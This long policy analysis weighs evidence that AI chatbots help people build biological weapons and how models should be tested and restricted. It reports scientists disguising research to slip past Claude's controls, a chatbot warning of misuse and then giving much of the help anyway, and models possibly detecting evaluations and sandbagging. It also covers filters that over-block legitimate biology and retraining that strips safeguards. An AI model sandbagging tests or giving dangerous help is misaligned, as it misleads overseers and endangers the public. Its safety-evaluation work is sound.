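Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that pooled the tasks and allowed for differences between people. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence.) If 20 out of 100 beginners could complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 28 could with AI, but the range runs from about 15, which would give a government little reason to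 worry, to about 52, which would give it a great deal.

The model gave a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all. That is decent evidence of some benefit, but it deserves less confidence than a test chosen in advance, because the researchers devised this analysis after the main comparison had proved too weak. The estimated gain for the central sequence of tasks was only 1.3-fold, again with a range that included no effect, so the 1.4-fold gain on each task did not appear to multiply into a much larger gain over the sequence.

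Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and the researchers had simplified some tasks. Participants also didn't have to use the product of one task in the next, so the nine who finished had not made a virus from start to finish by themselves. Other features made the work harder. Participants could work only during the sessions, had no one to advise them, and had to stop after eight weeks.

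One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. It had a representative on the advisory board that reviewed the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their main measure before the trial began, which limits how much anyone could have shaped the result afterwards.

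### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Anthropic has reported that Claude's score on a written test of virology troubleshooting rose within a year from below expert level to comfortably above it. Such results suggest that a beginner with Claude should do well in a laboratory. The traditional explanation for why they might not is that beginners lack tacit knowledge.

In a 2025 paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that scientists have already written down much of the supposedly tacit knowledge involved in building viruses, and that a chatbot can pass it on. They divided the work into elements that can be described in words, and found that three leading 2024 models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Their conclusion conflicts with RAND's report from a year earlier, though they examined newer models and a laboratory procedure instead of an attack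 plan.

However, Brent and McKelvey judged the models' instructions without watching a beginner try to follow them. Hong and colleagues did watch beginners, and their results support parts of both positions.

Of the people with only the internet, 55% managed to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. The task was thought to depend on tacit knowledge that scientists traditionally learn from a mentor, such as how to keep cells free of contamination and recognise healthy ones by eye. The result supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that outsiders can learn bench skills without a teacher, but not the claim that AI makes this possible, because these people had no access to AI.

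Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. A video can show how to hold a tool or what a healthy sample looks like, while a chatbot usually has to describe it. Participants could send photographs to the models, but 40% of the AI group never did. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group, who couldn't use them, became more convinced that AI would have helped.

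Errors in the models' advice were an obstacle, as was a lack of manual skill. In the DNA assembly task, the models often supplied wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at a similar rate. This kind of information is easy to write down, so a more accurate model could remove that obstacle without improving anyone's manual skill. Hong and colleagues note that newer software designed for biology already makes fewer such mistakes, and they warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

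That warning is important because Zhang and Hong, both published in February 2026, tested models from 2025, and developers have released several more capable generations since then. Their results are a rough lower bound on what a beginner could achieve with today's models if the safeguards were off, assuming that newer models are at least as helpful.

### Trained scientists

Most of this evidence concerns beginners. Trained scientists already have the bench skills that many people in Hong's trial lacked. Hong and colleagues suggest that scientists' ability to judge a chatbot's answers partly explains why the trial's results differ so much from recent demonstrations in which AI helped trained researchers work faster.

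Those demonstrations involved ordinary science and did not measure the risk of misuse. Among the main experiments, only OpenAI's compared trained biologists with and without a chatbot, and it tested what they could write in a few hours with a model from 2023. RAND's teams usually included someone with relevant biology experience, but they too produced only documents. Zhang measured experts without AI, and Hong excluded anyone with real laboratory experience.

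A trial with skilled people would be harder to run safely. Researchers can measure uplift in beginners with a harmless task, such as keeping cells alive. To test whether AI helps a virologist do something dangerous, they would need a task that virologists find difficult, and nobody should practise many of those. They could use a harmless task of similar difficulty, as Hong did, but would then have to show that success at it predicts success at the dangerous one.

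Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows that at least one developer now worries about sophisticated users. The company had judged its 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help such users with dangerous biological research, so it aimed those models' safeguards mostly at beginners who might try to recreate known weapons. It no longer considers that focus sufficient for its current models.

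### Suspected cases of misuse

Real attacks are too rare to show whether AI has made a difference. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks among almost 210,000 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, and most of the 36 killed nobody. Even if the number doubled, it could take years to tell whether chatbots were responsible. Individual cases can still show who is trying to use AI and for what.

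The best-known criminal case involves a doctor in the Indian state of Gujarat. According to *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India* (2025), published by the Indian think tank SSPC, police arrested him on 8 November 2025 and found firearms and the raw material for the poison ricin. They also arrested two other men. Police told ThePrint, in *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, that the doctor had begun making ricin at his home and in his restaurant, but that they did not yet know how pure it was or whom he meant to attack.

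Although the doctor reportedly consulted ChatGPT, the case is poor evidence of uplift. He had trained as a physician in China, so he was not a complete beginner, and criminals were making ricin long before chatbots existed. Ricin also does not spread from person to person, so it poses a very different threat from a virus that could cause a pandemic. To show uplift, investigators would have to find something in his conversations that he needed and could not easily have found elsewhere.

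The other main evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five biological cases in which researchers used Claude for advanced dual-use work. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the scientists got around controls that block users in certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies what it had found.

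In one case from May 2026, a scientist wanted help writing a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the proposal had links to a military research institute. Other cases involved software for optimising toxins and similar work on another virus.

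The evidence is weaker than Engadget's headline suggests. Anthropic was unsure what the scientists intended, and it didn't name them or their countries. Some laboratories do this kind of research to prepare for natural outbreaks, and the US government funded some of it until recently. A scientist might also hide a project from Anthropic only because the company blocks users in their country. The military connection and the concealment are good reasons for suspicion, but they don't prove that anyone was building a weapon.

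The cases show that safeguards must deal with skilled people backed by institutions, as well as with amateurs. They are weaker evidence of how much Claude helped. None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, and help with a grant application may save a scientist a few days of writing without making any experiment more likely to work. Anthropic could also report only the misuse it detected, and it had no comparison group of similar scientists working without Claude.

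## How should a model's biological capability be tested, and by whom?

Trials with people give the best evidence of uplift, but they are too slow to repeat for every new model. If all 153 people in Hong's trial had attended all 39 sessions, they would have spent a combined total of almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory. Developers had released several newer generations of models within months of the results. Evaluators therefore need quicker tests to identify which models to study more closely.

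Testers need access to a version of the model that answers dangerous questions, so who runs the tests matters as much as which tests they run. Developers do most of the testing themselves. The US government's testing centre has a small budget and no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research.

### Defining the threat and writing the questions

An evaluation begins by describing what the attacker knows, what resources they have and which part of the work they need help with. In 2025 Anthropic was mainly worried about people with a basic scientific education trying to acquire a biological weapon. It gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one, and biodefence experts marked the plans for overall quality and critical failures. That trial suits the threat Anthropic had in mind, but it provides little evidence about whether the same model could help a trained virologist.

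Once the threat is clear, someone has to turn it into questions. In February 2024 three researchers from SecureBio, including Esvelt, advised NIST on how to do this. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) recommended three kinds of test:

- Multiple-choice questions are cheap and easy to mark, and every model can take the same ones. They mostly measure knowledge.
- Open-ended questions are closer to how people use a chatbot. Experts would need a long time to read all the answers, so a second AI model marks them against a rubric, though it may share the first model's mistakes.
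- Tasks require the model to solve a concrete problem in biology, sometimes by operating other software. They provide the most realistic evidence, but some are too dangerous to run, and evaluators have to find a harmless substitute.

They also warned that the method of scoring can make an ability seem to appear overnight. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that three successive models give the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 20%, 45% and 55%. An ordinary test marks the first two models wrong and the third right. The Brier score, one of the measures they suggest, uses the probability itself:

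Brier score = (1 − probability given to the correct answer)²

The three models score 0.64, 0.30 and 0.20, where lower is better. An evaluator using this measure would have seen the improvement coming.

### Testing with the safeguards off

A model that refuses a question may still be capable of answering it, which limited what RAND could learn from its early trial. Evaluators therefore have to measure what a model can do separately from how well its safeguards restrict it.

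Esvelt and colleagues wanted developers to test both the version they planned to release and a version retrained to remove its safeguards. If only the retrained version crossed a danger threshold, they suggested the developer might have to keep the model's parameters private, because anyone who downloaded them could do the same retraining.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection, refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over several kinds of harm. This figure is useful to a company that plans to offer Beam to its customers, but it gives very little information about what a determined person could get from a modified copy.

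### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biological test of AI models is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed and published in April 2025 with researchers from MIT, the Center for AI Safety and a Brazilian university. Its questions describe a problem in a virology laboratory and ask how to fix it. The test was meant to measure the practical judgement that textbooks tend to leave out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 questions, of which 172 need images.

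Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on the test, the figure that Zhang and colleagues later used as their comparison. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts, according to CSIS. The experts had answered questions within their own specialities, so breadth of knowledge alone does not explain o3's result. Anthropic also reported that Claude had overtaken the experts on this test.

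The experts' low average suggests that the questions were very hard or the marking strict. It doesn't mean that virologists make the wrong decision four times out of five at work, where they can normally repeat an experiment, look something up over several days or ask a colleague.

The small number of questions also makes it hard to distinguish models of similar ability. A model that can't read images can attempt only 107 of the 279. If it could answer half of all such questions, its score could fall anywhere from about 40% to 60% by chance. With all 279 questions, the range would be about 44% to 56%. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore be due to chance.

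### Why a high score does not prove uplift

The Virology Capabilities Test tests a model working alone on problems that an expert has already described clearly. A beginner in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong, then work out which details matter and describe them. That helps explain why the beginners in Zhang's study often scored lower with a model than the model did alone, and why Hong's trial, a few months after the o3 result, found no clear benefit in the laboratory.

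A low score on a written test is more informative than a high one. A model that can't solve written virology problems, even with its safeguards off and skilled people writing the prompts, is unlikely to guide a novice through real ones. Written tests are therefore a good way to identify models too weak to give much help, and they worked well while most models were weak. The best models now outscore experts, so the tests can't rule out that these models would help a novice, and evaluators have to use slower and more expensive evidence.

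### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Even the results of a trial with people can require judgement to interpret. For its written planning trial, Anthropic set 80% as the score at which it would consider a model to substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. CSIS reports that the average score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 80%, but one Anthropic employee scored 91%.

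Anthropic went by the average score, which is reasonable if the question is how much the model helps a typical person. A government worried about a single attack has more reason to look at the best users, since only one attacker has to succeed. But a single high score can be luck, and an employee of the developer may be unusually good at using its model. A larger trial could report both the average and the share of people who score above 80%, which would be much more informative for officials than either number from a handful of participants.

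The decision also depends on whether companies must prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would let someone with a basic scientific education build a weapon. It had not shown that the model would do so. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. If companies had to prove danger before adding safeguards, the model would be on sale while they waited for large trials. Having to prove safety instead will lead them to restrict some models that pose little risk.

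### Weaknesses of the tests

A test is "saturated" when the best models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. Evaluators can respond by writing harder tests, such as the newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores on this test of 61% for Beam and 31% for experts. So models, including one that anyone can download, already score well above experts on the newer test too.

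Making test questions harder is useful only up to a point. If a question is too hard for nearly every specialist, it is difficult to find enough people who can confirm the right answer, and answering it correctly may have little to do with what an attacker needs.

Trials with people can have a similar problem. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. AI can't help much if people already succeed without it. Hong's trial had the opposite problem, because the central tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed.

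Many tests also lack a proper human baseline. A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what a virologist, a biology student and a member of the public would score with the same time and internet access. Good baselines are expensive because they require specialists' time, and evaluators can publish impressive scores without them.

A model may also recognize from signs such as the format of the questions that it is being tested, and respond differently than it would to a customer. It might refuse more often, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are, or give worse answers, which would make it look less capable. Evaluators can hide test questions among ordinary requests. They can also briefly retrain a copy of the model on similar questions. If the copy's score jumps after very little training, the model probably had the knowledge already.

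Developers have good reasons to keep test questions secret. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then recall the answers instead of working them out, and some of the answers could help an attacker. But secrecy also hides bad questions, generous marking and unfair comparisons. Developers could reduce this problem without releasing anything dangerous by publishing the number of questions, the marking method, the human baseline and the margin of error, and by letting a trusted outsider check the questions.

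### Testing by the developer alone

Developers have practical advantages as testers. They can test a model repeatedly during training, they have the version without safeguards, and they pay for the work themselves. Dangerous answers also stay inside the company.

The obvious objection to a company testing its own model is that it makes money by releasing the model. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that companies set their own thresholds, use different methods and can withdraw their commitments, and that competition pushes them towards restraint only where it suits their business. The differences in method alone are a serious problem for governments, which can't compare two companies' results if the companies used different questions and volunteers.

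Companies can answer that they have published findings that hurt them, as Anthropic did with its planning trials. But they may stop publishing when the findings become more damaging, and some developers may never test for the risk at all. Developers should keep testing their own models, but others should be able to check the results.

### Testing by a government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart are government institutes that test models by agreement with their developers. The American institute began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The Trump administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

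Anthropic has let both institutes test its models before release, and says it benefited "immensely" from the collaboration. The institutes have no product to sell, and they can apply the same test to competing companies. Governments also know more than companies do about who might be planning an attack. CSIS wanted CAISI to go beyond chatbots and lead tests of biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, with support from the interagency TRAINS Taskforce and other countries' institutes.

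CAISI has little money to do all this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article from 8 November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would therefore be roughly $80 million. CAISI may not receive the full $10 million. The congressional statement that accompanied the 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "up to" that amount for expanding AI work through CAISI, out of at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST.

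The centre has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported in July that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Keeping the results private removes much of the benefit of having a public tester. An unpublished result may still help the developer fix a problem, but other scientists can't check it and the public can't use it to judge a company's claims.

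CAISI's independence is another concern. According to ABC News, two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings, including those about biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

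CAISI's legal position makes the problem worse, because no statute establishes it or requires it to publish anything. A bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would change part of this by putting the centre into law and authorising its funding. A House committee approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, describes a House bill from the summer that would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present allocation. On 24 November its sponsors still hoped to pass it before the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control.

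Ten times the money would let CAISI hire virologists and pay for proper human baselines. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The centre would also still depend on companies' cooperation unless the law required them to hand over their models. That dependence would give it a reason to be lenient about one model so that the company would let it test the next.

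### Classified testing by security agencies

The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) test the most powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

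This would close the main gap in Trump's June order, under which access is voluntary and the test covers only hacking. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. Testers need clearances because a realistic test may draw on secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do, and because the model's answers may be dangerous.

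However, the NSA specialises in intercepting communications and breaking codes, so it would have to hire biologists or borrow them from other agencies. Its findings would be even harder for outside scientists to check than CAISI's. Secrecy also works less well for biology than for nuclear weapons, because most of the people who could spot a flawed test are at universities.

The bill's timetable is also tight, giving the NSA 30 days with a possible extension of another 30. A two-day planning trial would fit into the first 30 days, but participants in Hong's trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory, not counting the time needed to analyse the results. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That addresses a legitimate worry about endless delay, but it also means that an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. Congress could reduce this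 risk by requiring companies to give the agency access during training.

### Licensed private auditors

The Belfer Center prefers a mixed system, based on an idea from the economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would set the level of safety it wanted and license private companies to check whether AI developers had reached it. Developers would have to pay for the audits. The auditors could set requirements and impose fines, and the government would assess the auditors.

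The argument for requiring private audits is mainly about staffing. Few people understand both AI and dangerous biology, and AI companies pay them far more than the government does. A private auditor could offer competitive salaries, and investors would have a reason to fund it because every large developer would have to buy audits. A similar market already exists without a legal requirement. For example, Reflection had Gray Swan test how well its model Beam resisted manipulation, and had Irregular test the model's hacking ability.

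But auditors who depend on the companies they check may go easy on them. The Belfer Center compares this danger to the one posed by credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Auditors could also merge until little competition remained, or soften their findings in the hope of a job at the developer. David Sacks argues that complex regulation favours large companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

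The Belfer Center proposes that developers fund the system without choosing their auditor or paying it directly. It also proposes high salaries for auditors, limits on their moving to companies they have audited, and lighter requirements for less capable and less risky models. The first rule is the most important, because an auditor that a developer can't dismiss has much less to lose by reporting unfavorable results. But it would require a law, and somebody in government who knows enough to tell a good auditor from a bad one. The plan therefore relies on CAISI or NIST to write the technical standards, so the government would still have to pay for a competent public institute.

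The same paper considers two alternatives that would use less direct supervision. Under one, developers would have to carry liability insurance, and insurers would charge less for models with better safeguards and tests. Insurers have experience pricing risk, but they have no record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a premium, and courts might struggle to decide whether the user or the developer was responsible. The other is technical standards, which experts can update faster than Congress can change a law. However, large companies can dominate the committees that write them, and the Belfer Center does not think standards would be enough by themselves.

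*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised House bill that would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. These requirements do not concern biology.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators inside the company could see more than those who receive a nearly finished model a few weeks before its release. They could track biological ability during training, compare versions with and without safeguards, and check that a low score was not the result of a careless test. Testing on site would also avoid the need to send dangerous material outside the company.

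When evaluators work inside a company, the company could limit what they see, choose people it expects to be sympathetic, or end the arrangement after a bad report. Evaluators who work beside the company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's assumptions. And each company would need its own biologists, when there are already too few for one public institute.

Most of these problems depend on the terms on which evaluators work. Evaluators would be more independent if someone other than the company being tested selected and paid them, as the Belfer Center proposes for auditors, and if they moved between companies. They would also need a guaranteed right to report dangerous results to the government, even when the details were too sensitive to publish.

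## What should developers restrict when a model is judged dangerous?

When tests have suggested that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the leading American companies have mostly released it anyway, but blocked the public from using it for the riskiest biology and offered fuller access to scientists they have vetted. These restrictions work only while the model stays on computers that the company controls.

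### What the thresholds cover

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. The table compares the biological thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 policy with those in the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025.

| Company | Help for people with little expertise | Help with new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons | CB-2: can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
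| OpenAI | High: meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1: substantially increases a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties | No separate level |

According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessments, the company's lower level applies only to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Help with a small poisoning would not count. None of the three companies defines "significantly", "meaningfully" or "substantially" numerically, so two of them could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

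Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, says the level used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To reach it, a model now has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like a higher bar, because a model could make a good team much faster without being able to replace its best scientist.

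In June 2026 Anthropic judged that a new model, Mythos 5, had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding might have been enough to cross the threshold as it was worded weeks earlier.

### Three decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger but narrow protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It describes filters that read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a small class of information related to weapons.

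OpenAI made a similar choice that July for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes the company admitting that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High. On one set of ten difficult biology questions, the agent got four right, compared with 1.5 for the earlier o3 model. Ten questions are too few to prove much, but OpenAI was deciding whether to take a precaution, and a false alarm would mainly have led to some unnecessary refusals.

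Anthropic (2026) treated two models from September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having reached CB-1 and judged that both fell short of CB-2. But it gave Opus 5.5 broader filters, which also limit biology research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities needed to develop new weapons.

In practice, then, Anthropic has an unnamed level between CB-1 and CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making such levels explicit and basing them on how far a model removes the obstacles that now stop people from making biological weapons. That would help outsiders, who currently learn that Anthropic has tightened its filters but not what result would make it tighten them again.

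They also have to take much of the judgement on trust. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the slightly earlier Mythos 5.1, agreed from the public evidence that the model was probably below CB-2, but objected that the finding depended heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a version of Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, but had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones.

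### Refusals and filters

The simplest restriction is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but it is unreliable. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared the safeguards on leading models to "a flimsy wooden fence". The New York Times describes a conversation in which ChatGPT warned that the help requested would be too easy to misuse, then gave much of it anyway.

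Developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers separately from the main model. Anthropic writes rules about what to allow and block, uses them to produce training examples, and trains the classifier on those examples.

There is decent evidence that adding classifiers works better than refusal training alone. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), using 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Adding them also raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by about 0.4 percentage points and the computing power needed to run it by about 24%. However, the test used a fixed set of artificial attacks, and a patient person can learn from each failed attempt.

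Companies also pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 for a general method of defeating ChatGPT's biology safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. A bounty helps the company fix the weaknesses people report, but the company learns little about the ones they miss. SecureBio tested a recent OpenAI model but did not systematically check how well the safeguards would withstand attack, and it remained uncertain whether they would stop a highly motivated user.

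### Removing dangerous texts from training data

A filter blocks hazardous information from a model's answers but leaves it in the model. Developers can instead try to prevent the model from learning it by removing hazardous papers from the training data. Soice and colleagues recommended this after the MIT classroom exercise in 2023.

The best-known test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining these models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The protection held up far better than methods that developers apply after training.

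But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. This is a serious limitation because chatbots now routinely search the web. The models were also small, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing material from the ordinary biology in its training data. Filtering also removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers, so a company that wants to serve those researchers would have to train a separate model.

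### Watching accounts and vetting users

Anthropic also monitors accounts on all its models for signs of misuse. Monitoring can catch what a filter misses, because a series of requests may look suspicious even if each one seems innocent. Monitoring led to the bans on scientists that Anthropic reported in September 2026. Its main weakness is that the company may notice the pattern only after the model has helped the user.

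Monitoring also requires the company to keep people's conversations. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that customers must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, though Anthropic is developing a system that would run the checks on the customer's own computers. A drug company with secret research has reason to dislike the default. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic imposed a similar rule on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, some independent evaluators withheld their private test questions. Others could not test Fable 5 fully because its filters blocked their questions or sent them to a weaker model.

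Trusted access gives vetted users, such as biodefence researchers, capabilities that developers withhold from the public. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to approved business customers in the United States, and in September it opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff working in a secure system.

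OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for developers doing defensive work on early detection, outbreak modelling and the screening of DNA orders. The users also include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to speed up vaccine development. If AI does make attacks easier, there is a strong case for giving these groups the best models first.

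Vetting works well against amateurs, who were the main concern in the 2023 debate, but is less reliable against insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and he would presumably have passed any check on his employer. The scientists whom Anthropic banned in 2026 also had real research careers, which is what vetters look for. A company can reduce this danger by also monitoring approved users and giving each laboratory only the abilities its project needs.

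The conditions may also exclude people who mean no harm. A small university laboratory in a poor country may lack the compliance department that a large drug company has to fill in the forms.

### The biologists' complaint

The argument over lost research became public when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. At first, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while the company built a more precise filter.

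In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that the filters blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also thought Anthropic was making strong claims about biological danger with little public evidence, and that these claims would invite heavy regulation. The US government had just ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, apparently because of the model's hacking ability, and Anthropic had taken it offline. The government later relented.

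The filters frustrated even some people who favour controls. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, complained that Claude kept switching to a weaker model, which made it harder to research an article in favour of screening DNA orders.

Some wrongful blocking is unavoidable when almost everyone who asks about biology is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million biology conversations is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it would block nine or ten dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. A company can defend that ratio only if a single failure could be catastrophic, and Anthropic argues that it could.

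On 7 August Anthropic released a more precise classifier, which sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model in the company's tests. In November it replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 and reported a further drop of about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, only about nine of every 100 questions originally diverted would still be diverted (100 × 0.15 × 0.6). This drop supports the complaint that most of the early diversions were unnecessary.

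Anthropic says that the newer filters are as robust as the old ones, but outsiders can do little to check this. The changes mostly helped patients, students and doctors. In August Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic admitted that the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, so professional researchers, who had the most to gain from the model, have to apply for Mythos or use a weaker model.

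If a developer switches users to a weaker model, that model has to be safe too. The New York Times found that an older version of Claude gave details about a threat to crops that a newer one refused to discuss. Anthropic said it had deliberately switched users to older models because they were less likely to provide harmful information.

### How much biology should the public get?

Esvelt told The New York Times that companies should censor a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. Critics reply that this would slow the search for new drugs. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, used Evo to design a virus that kills bacteria. He sees "tremendous upside" in the technology but says the latest version of Evo could generate toxins nobody has seen before.

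An example from Anthropic supports the critics. Scientists had to isolate the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in order to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A filter that blocked all work on toxins would have blocked that project.

How long a filter delays drug development depends on how much of the work it affects. OpenAI says it takes 10 to 15 years to get from choosing a drug target to American approval, and argues that better choices at the beginning improve everything that follows. But a lot of those years are spent on animal studies, clinical trials and regulatory review, which a chatbot's refusal does not affect. If better AI advice would save one year out of twelve, withholding it from a legitimate laboratory would delay that laboratory's drug by a year, whereas a two-week wait for approved access would delay it by only two weeks.

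Esvelt's proposal is reasonable if approval is quick and open to small laboratories, but otherwise it would hold back legitimate research. The effect of a restriction also depends on the subject. Few doctors or drug developers need advice on making a virus spread more easily, so companies can withhold it from the public without disrupting much medical work. Toxicology is part of everyday drug development, so blocking it shuts out far more people. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic has acknowledged "accepting some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", which is easier to defend for the first few weeks after a launch than as a permanent policy.

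### Models that anyone can download

Almost none of these restrictions work on open-weight models. A user who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the classifiers and undo the refusals with a little retraining, and nobody monitors their use. NIST (2026) notes that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

Biden's 2023 order asked for advice on open models, and the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration gave it in July 2024. The agency recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict their release for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. It advised officials to gather evidence on how much risk open models add, compared with closed models and existing technology, and to be ready to act if that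 risk grew.

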